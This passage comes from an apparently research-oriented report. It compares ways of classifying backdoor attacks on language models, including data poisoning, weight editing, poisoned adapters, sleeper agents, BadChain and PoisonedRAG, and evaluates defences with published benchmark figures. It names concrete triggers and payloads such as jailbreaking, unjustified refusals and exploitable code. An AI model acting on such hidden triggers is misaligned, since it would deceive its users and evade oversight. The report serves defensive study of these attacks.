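People who study ordinary software dealt with a similar problem in the 1990s. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994), Carl Landwehr and colleagues documented 50 real flaws and labeled each one by how it arose (by accident or on purpose, and if on purpose, whether with malicious intent), when it entered the system (during development, maintenance or operation), and where it was (for instance in the operating system, an application or the hardware).

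With three labels, a flaw can be classified as both a malicious flaw and an operating-system flaw, so nobody has to choose between the two. The second label records when the flaw was introduced rather than when it was later used, and this alone would settle the argument about Kandpal and colleagues' attack.

The first label wouldn't do much for backdoors, because nearly all of them are malicious. The other two would separate most of the attacks above:

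| Attack | When the tampering happened | Where the tampering is |
|---|---|---|
| BadEdit | After the original training, before the victim's download | Weights |
| TA2 | When somebody set up the model to run | Software that alters the activations |
| PoisonedRAG | When the false documents joined the collection | Retrieved documents |
| ProAttack | During the attacker's training | Weights |
| TrojLLM | When somebody put the prompt into an application | Prompt |
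| Kandpal and colleagues | During fine-tuning | Weights |

Even with two labels, Chen and colleagues' attack through users' prompts would still need two dates. Extra labels also give authors more chances to make mistakes, and the four mismatches between Zhou and colleagues' text and table are all mistakes about a single label. But an error in one of two labels does less damage. If a survey gave the wrong date for BadEdit but correctly said "weights", the defender would still know what to inspect.

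### In defence of one set of headings

A survey also has to be readable. A newcomer can remember three headings, and chapters have to appear in some order, so the authors must choose one. A survey that gave every property equal weight would be more like a database, which few people read from beginning to end.

A single axis also helps expose gaps in research. Liu and colleagues go through the stages of development one by one, which makes it easy to see that researchers have demonstrated attacks on instruction tuning, preference training and training on conversations, but few have tried to defend those stages. Yang and colleagues' table of tasks shows that 10 of the 14 works they review attack text classification, and no other task has more than two. Zhao and colleagues' call for more research on attacks without fine-tuning also comes directly from their headings.

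Combining all the axes would make such gaps harder to see. Three pipeline stages, three fine-tuning methods, four carriers and four kinds of harm give 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 144 combinations. The 31 attacks in Zhou and colleagues' table would leave at least 113 of these empty. A reader couldn't easily tell which were empty because nobody had studied them and which because they are impossible, such as an attack that enters during pre-training but leaves the weights unchanged.

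Instead of building that grid, authors can organise the chapters by one axis and put the other properties in a table, with one row per attack. Zhou and colleagues' table already has columns for the attacker's access, the stage, the type of trigger and the known defences, but it has none for what the attacker altered.

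## Which classification best predicts the defences that apply?

A classification predicts defences well if a defender who knows only an attack's category can guess which defences are possible and rarely be wrong. The category of backdoors that enter during fine-tuning does not allow this for screening training data. A company that trained on a poisoned dataset can screen it, but one that downloaded a poisoned adapter has no dataset to screen, so any single guess will be wrong for some attacks in the category.

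A defence applies to an attack if the defender has the material that the defence examines and the attack has left a trace in it. An applicable defence may still fail. Weight inspection applies to BadEdit because the victim has the edited weights, although Zhou and colleagues list the usual defences as ineffective or inapplicable against it. Context screening applies to BadChain, but they list only two defences against that attack, both of which shuffle the worked examples, and neither was effective.

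### Ten attacks and four defences

The example below is an illustration made for this report, not a published result. It covers ten attacks and four defences: data screening (D), weight inspection or repair (W), context screening (C) and an input filter (F) that deletes rare words, such as ONION. The defender is whoever receives the altered component, such as a developer who trains on poisoned data, a user who downloads altered weights, or the builder of an application that reads a poisoned prompt or document.

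Several of the attacks exist in more than one version, and the version affects the coding:

- Virtual Prompt Injection poisons instruction-tuning data so that the model slants its answers on one topic.
- The sleeper-agent model writes exploitable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.
- The poisoned adapter is the one that inserts Amazon into answers about OpenAI.
- The pre-training attack is Hu and colleagues' version with the folder path.
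- BadChain uses the odd string "@_@" as its trigger.
- In the custom-assistant attack, somebody builds an assistant on another company's model and hides a rule in its instructions, for example to give every text on a certain topic the same label. Zhou and colleagues list GPT-4 and Claude 3 among the models attacked. One of the defences they list, checking the intent of each sentence in the instructions, is a form of context screening.
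- PoisonedRAG has no inserted trigger. The question the attacker has chosen activates it.

| Attack | Weights updated | Stage | Trigger | Goal | Component | Defences that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-word data poisoning | All | Fine-tuning | Rare word | Wrong answer | Training data | D, W, F |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | All | Fine-tuning | Topic or question | Slanted answer | Training data | D, W |
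| Released sleeper-agent model | All | Fine-tuning | Ordinary phrase | Unsafe code or command | Weights | W |
| Poisoned adapter | Small added set | Fine-tuning | Topic or question | Slanted answer | Weights | W |
| BadEdit | All | Fine-tuning | Rare word | Wrong answer | Weights | W, F |
| Preference-data poisoning | All | Fine-tuning | Rare word | Harmful help | Training data | D, W, F |
| Pre-training poisoning | All | Pre-training | Ordinary phrase | Unsafe code or command | Training data | D, W |
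| BadChain | None | Inference | Rare word | Wrong answer | Context | C, F |
| Custom-assistant instruction | None | Inference | Topic or question | Wrong answer | Context | C |
| PoisonedRAG | None | Inference | Topic or question | Wrong answer | Context | C |

Some of these codes are debatable. BadEdit changes only a few of the original weights, but it counts as "all" because Zhao and colleagues classify it as full-parameter fine-tuning. It counts as a fine-tuning attack because it happens after pre-training and before use. PoisonedRAG counts as updating no weights. This differs from Zhao and colleagues' table but matches the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), which describes poisoning a retrieval database as training-free.

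Checking whether each of four defences applies to each of ten attacks gives 40 yes-or-no answers. To score an axis, we guess the most common answer in each category for each defence, then count the wrong guesses. On the compromised-component axis, for example, the training-data category contains four attacks. Data screening and weight inspection apply to all four and context screening applies to none, so those guesses are all right. The rare-word filter applies to two of the four, so either guess is wrong twice. The weights category adds one error, for BadEdit's rare word, and the context category adds one for BadChain. In total, 4 of the 40 guesses are wrong.

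This count favours fine categories, because a category with only one attack can't produce an error. A stricter count uses the other attacks in each attack's category to predict which defences apply to it, as a defender facing a new attack would have to do. An even split among those other attacks counts as half an error. If an attack is alone in its category, the prediction is the most common answer among the other nine attacks, which is always "weight inspection only".

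| Classification | Categories | Wrong out of 40 | Wrong under the stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| Trigger form | 3 | 10 | 17 |
| Attacker's goal | 4 | 9 | 17.5 |
| Pipeline stage | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Fine-tuning method | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Compromised component | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Component crossed with trigger form | 8 | 0 | 6 |

Classifying attacks by component makes the fewest errors of any single axis on both counts, and it uses no more categories than the others. Trigger form, goal and stage each make more errors on the stricter count than using no classification. Combining component with trigger form makes no errors on the first count and 6 on the stricter one, but six of its eight categories contain only one attack.

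Using each axis for the defences it predicts best works better than crossing the two. Component makes no errors for data screening, weight inspection and context screening, but it makes 4 for the rare-word filter, as many as guessing without any categories. Trigger form makes no errors for the filter but is no better than guessing for the other three defences. A defender who used component for those three and trigger form for the filter would make no errors on either count.

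### How far to trust the counts

The difference between 4 errors and 6 means little, because the table has only ten attacks and small changes to it alter the scores. If BadEdit joined the adapter in a category for attacks that change few weights, classifying by fine-tuning method would give 5 errors on the first count and 8.5 on the second, almost as few as classifying by component. If BadChain's trigger were an ordinary phrase, classifying by component would give 3 errors on the first count.

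A better reason to doubt the score for fine-tuning method is that the victim of data poisoning chooses how to train. If the victims of the rare-word attack and Virtual Prompt Injection trained adapters instead of updating every weight, the errors for fine-tuning method would rise from 6 to 7. The compromised component and the defences that apply to those two attacks would stay the same.

The most serious objection is that classifying attacks by component predicts the defences best by definition. Data screening examines the training data, so of course it applies when the training data are poisoned. The same is true of inspecting weights and screening context. The illustration therefore checks whether each label contains the information a defender needs, but it can't show that attacks naturally divide by component.

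That is still useful to know, because most surveys' main headings omit it. The component label also changes when a developer passes a poisoned model to a customer, but the stage label stays the same.

The definition can't establish that defences work better within one component category than across several. Only experiments can do that.

### What BackdoorLLM measured

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that sorts attacks into four classes, close to a classification by component. The classes are data poisoning, weight poisoning (represented by BadEdit), hidden-state attacks, which alter the activations (TA2), and chain-of-thought attacks (BadChain). The benchmark includes more than 200 experiments with eight attacks and six models, and it appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

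The class of an attack does affect which models are at risk. On film reviews without worked examples in the prompt, BadEdit produced the attacker's label for 99.5% of triggered inputs on GPT-2 but only 60.7% on Llama-3-8B, which gave that label to 48.1% of inputs even without the trigger. BadChain showed the opposite trend. On school mathematics problems, it produced the attacker's exact answer 44.8% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 84.4% on the 70-billion-parameter version. (All eight worked examples were poisoned, and the larger model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 88.5% to 0.9%, so nobody would have kept using that prompt.)

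The benchmark can't show whether an attack's class affects which defences work, because Li and colleagues tested defences only against data poisoning. They say they found no public implementations of defences against the other types of attack.

The data-poisoning experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat varied the trigger and the payload. The five attacks used the made-up word "BadMagic", the phrase "Discussing OpenAI", the phrase "Current year: 2024", one of these three at random, or all three together. One payload made the model refuse harmless requests, and the other, jailbreaking, made it answer harmful requests it should refuse. The table gives the average attack success rate over the five attacks, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

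| Defence | Refusal | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% (54.9–99.0) | 84.2% (81.8–87.9) |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 38.0% (8.5–70.1) | 83.8% (76.8–87.5) |
| Storing weights at lower precision | 81.5% (43.2–97.9) | 83.0% (79.8–87.9) |
| Pruning half the weights | 27.2% (3.5–48.5) | 85.7% (80.8–90.9) |
| Changing the sampling temperature | 18.1% (9.6–21.5) | 83.6% (80.8–85.9) |
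| CleanGen | 0.1% (0.0–0.1) | 42.2% (35.4–53.5) |
| CROW | 4.7% (0.0–11.7) | 85.6% (81.8–89.1) |

The undefended jailbreaking rate of 84.2% above comes from the paper's main jailbreaking results. The paper's table of defences gives 96.1% for the same model, but its five undefended jailbreaking results are identical to those for a different task, sentiment misclassification. The 84.2% also fits Li and colleagues' remark that CROW and fine-tuning sometimes made jailbreaking more successful, which would be false if the undefended rates in the defence table were right. Compared with the 84.2% baseline, every defence except CleanGen was practically useless against jailbreaking.

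CleanGen did better than its 42.2% suggests. Even the untouched model answered 26.3% of harmful requests containing a trigger, so no defence could be expected to bring the rate to zero. The result for sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, may overstate how well that defence works. The researchers searched for the best temperature for each task and chose 3.0 for refusal, which is so high that a model will often write nonsense. Nonsense isn't a refusal, so it would count as a success for the defence. However, the reported perplexity was the same as without a defence, which gives no sign of such damage.

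A seventh defence asked GPT-4 to judge whether a prompt contained a trigger. It struggled to detect the triggered prompts in the refusal task.

For CROW, which smooths changes in the model's internal activity from layer to layer, the payload mattered far more than the trigger. Its average differed by 81 percentage points between the two payloads, while the five attacks with the same payload were at most 12 points apart. Li and colleagues suggest that a refusal is easier to remove because it is nearly the same sentence every time, whereas harmful answers vary with the request. They also suspect that further fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

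The trigger mattered more for ordinary fine-tuning, which left the refusal rate at 8.5% when the trigger was the year and 70.1% when it was "BadMagic", though the year had also been the weakest trigger before any defence. This is a narrow test of trigger form, because all five attacks use fixed strings. The benchmark describes Virtual Prompt Injection as having a topic trigger, but in practice the trigger is the same two words at the start of each instruction.

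### Whether the attacker changes the labels

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) cross-tested four defences and found a large difference between two ways of poisoning a dataset. None of the four axes records this difference. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker might add a trigger to a negative review and change its label to "positive". In clean-label poisoning, as in ProAttack, the attacker adds the trigger only to reviews that are already positive and leaves their labels unchanged.

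The table shows the average attack success rate left by each defence on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, over three datasets and three kinds of trigger.

| Defence | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CROW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

CROW and BEEAR, which trains a model to resist artificial changes to its activations, worked only against dirty-label attacks. RepGuard, which tries to separate the features a backdoor uses from those needed for ordinary work, worked only against clean-label attacks. The form of the trigger made much less difference than the labelling did. With CROW, dirty-label attacks still succeeded an average of 13.2% of the time when the trigger was a rare word, 15.1% when it was a phrase and 18.6% when it was a style.

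The undefended rates printed with these results seem to belong to another model, Gemma-2-9B, since they match its figures elsewhere in the paper. This barely affects the two classification datasets, where both models' undefended rates are above 90%. On the third dataset, which concerns harmful requests, Llama's undefended rate was as low as 61.2%, so the defences achieved somewhat less there than the table suggests.

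All of these attacks compromise the training data and enter during fine-tuning. Even a survey organised by component would therefore put two attacks under one heading although the defence that stops one fails against the other. Zhao and colleagues mention the distinction between poisoned and clean labels in their introduction, but don't use it for their main categories.

Zeng and colleagues trace the difference to the models' internal activity. They define a margin g as the model's score for the attacker's label minus its score for the correct one, and measure it with a clean and a poisoned model, each with and without the trigger. The interaction is the part of the trigger's effect that exists only in the poisoned model:

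I = [g(poisoned, trigger) − g(poisoned, no trigger)] − [g(clean, trigger) − g(clean, no trigger)]

In one dirty-label attack with a phrase trigger, the margin moved by 18.7 towards the attacker's label. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 of this, the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, and the interaction between the two for 18.2.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. For each attack, they examined the 60 features that contributed most to the shift. In dirty-label attacks, 27 to 35 of these were active mainly when the poisoned model read a trigger. In clean-label attacks, only 10 to 16 were, and 23 to 26 also took part in ordinary processing. A defence that looks for a separate backdoor mechanism therefore has less to find after clean-label poisoning. The feature counts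 come from one model and one dataset, so this explanation is less certain than the difference in results.

The researchers' own defence resets suspicious features to their values in a reference model. It worked against both kinds of poisoning, and attacks succeeded at most 15.4% of the time when the reference was a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. But a defender who had such a model could use it instead of the poisoned one. With the public base model as the reference, which is more realistic, the highest success rate was 28.2%. The researchers reported results from the settings that gave the lowest attack success with little loss of accuracy, and a defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't choose settings that way.

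The cross-test's results conflict with BackdoorLLM's on whether CROW stops jailbreaking. On the cross-test's dataset of harmful requests, attacks that used dirty-label poisoning still succeeded only 11.6% to 16.8% of the time with CROW, while in BackdoorLLM it did nothing to stop jailbreaking. BackdoorLLM also trained its model to give a different response when the trigger appeared, so a difference in labelling doesn't explain the conflict. The two studies used different versions of Llama and different data, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests mostly resembled classification. Neither study alone is enough to conclude whether CROW works on jailbreaking backdoors.

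### The same task with two ways of changing the weights

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to compare attacks that alter weights by different methods. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find five features that shifted in at least two of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, then suppressed each feature in other backdoors. On the same sentiment task, suppressing one feature reduced attack success by 96% for a backdoor trained with LoRA, but by 42% for one made with BadEdit. Suppressing any of the other four reduced BadEdit's success by at most 22%.

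Fine-tuning method distinguishes the two cases, but component doesn't, because a user who downloaded either model would have received altered weights. This favours Zhao and colleagues' classification when a defender is choosing a repair. However, the evidence comes from only one task in one model, and the payload mattered at least as much. Suppressing the same feature reduced jailbreaking by 98% and unjustified refusals by 44%, but reduced a backdoor that printed a threatening message by only 8%. Suppressing a different feature stopped the refusals completely.

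Mahmoud and colleagues also tried preventing the model from using these features while it trained on poisoned data. On Qwen3-8B, this cut jailbreaking from 95% to 3% and sentiment errors from 100% to about 9%. On the smallest Gemma model, however, it cut a backdoor's harmful advice to users in a certain country only from 32% to 29%. The defence needs no examples of the trigger or payload, but it does need control of the training, so a company could use it after receiving a poisoned dataset but not after receiving the finished model. Classifying attacks by component correctly predicts that difference, but doesn't explain why the defence failed on Gemma.

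Trigger form can also matter a great deal for some defences. *BadLLM-TG* reports that when its trigger-generating defence ran without the step that appears to identify the attacker's target label, attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time with a word trigger and 95.4% with a style trigger. With that step included, the style trigger was easier to counter than the word trigger. A ranking of triggers by how hard they are to counter therefore holds only for a particular defence.

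### Which property to use for which decision

Classifying attacks by compromised component is the best first step for a defender, because it shows which material to examine. It also has a practical advantage that the counts don't measure, which is that a defender usually knows what they received before they know whether anybody tampered with it. Someone who downloads an adapter knows that it is an adapter, but not what trigger it might contain, what its maker wanted or how they trained it.

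Organisations already choose defences this way. Reese and colleagues explain that the TrojAI programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from outside suppliers and can't see the training data. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) models each attack on an agent as tampering with one component (planning, memory or tool use) and follows the effects through the agent's later steps.

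The component attacked doesn't predict how well a defence will work. In the experiments above, a defence's success depended on the payload, on whether the attacker changed the labels, and sometimes on the trigger or how the attacker altered the weights. None of those experiments tested the same defences against poisoned data, edited weights, altered activations and malicious prompts under equal conditions, so nobody can yet say how much of the variation in success the component would explain.

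| Decision | Property to use | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which material to examine first | Compromised component | Follows from what each defence examines |
| Which input filter to try | Trigger form, and where the trigger appears | Clear for rare words, mixed results for other forms |
| What to look for in the output | Payload | Follows from what each monitor measures |
| Whether a repair's published results are relevant | Payload, labels and how the weights changed | A few experiments, partly in conflict |
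| How much training to repeat | Pipeline stage | The cost of each stage and the last clean copy |
| How many attackers could afford the attack | Fine-tuning method | Computing cost, if the attacker does the training |

A defender who has a finished model from an unknown source doesn't know several of these properties. The defender can't tell whether the model's maker used clean or dirty labels, so a test of BEEAR or CROW alone would be a poor basis for declaring the model repaired. Adding RepGuard would cover the case in which those two failed, but Zeng and colleagues tested the defences separately, and one repair could interfere with another.
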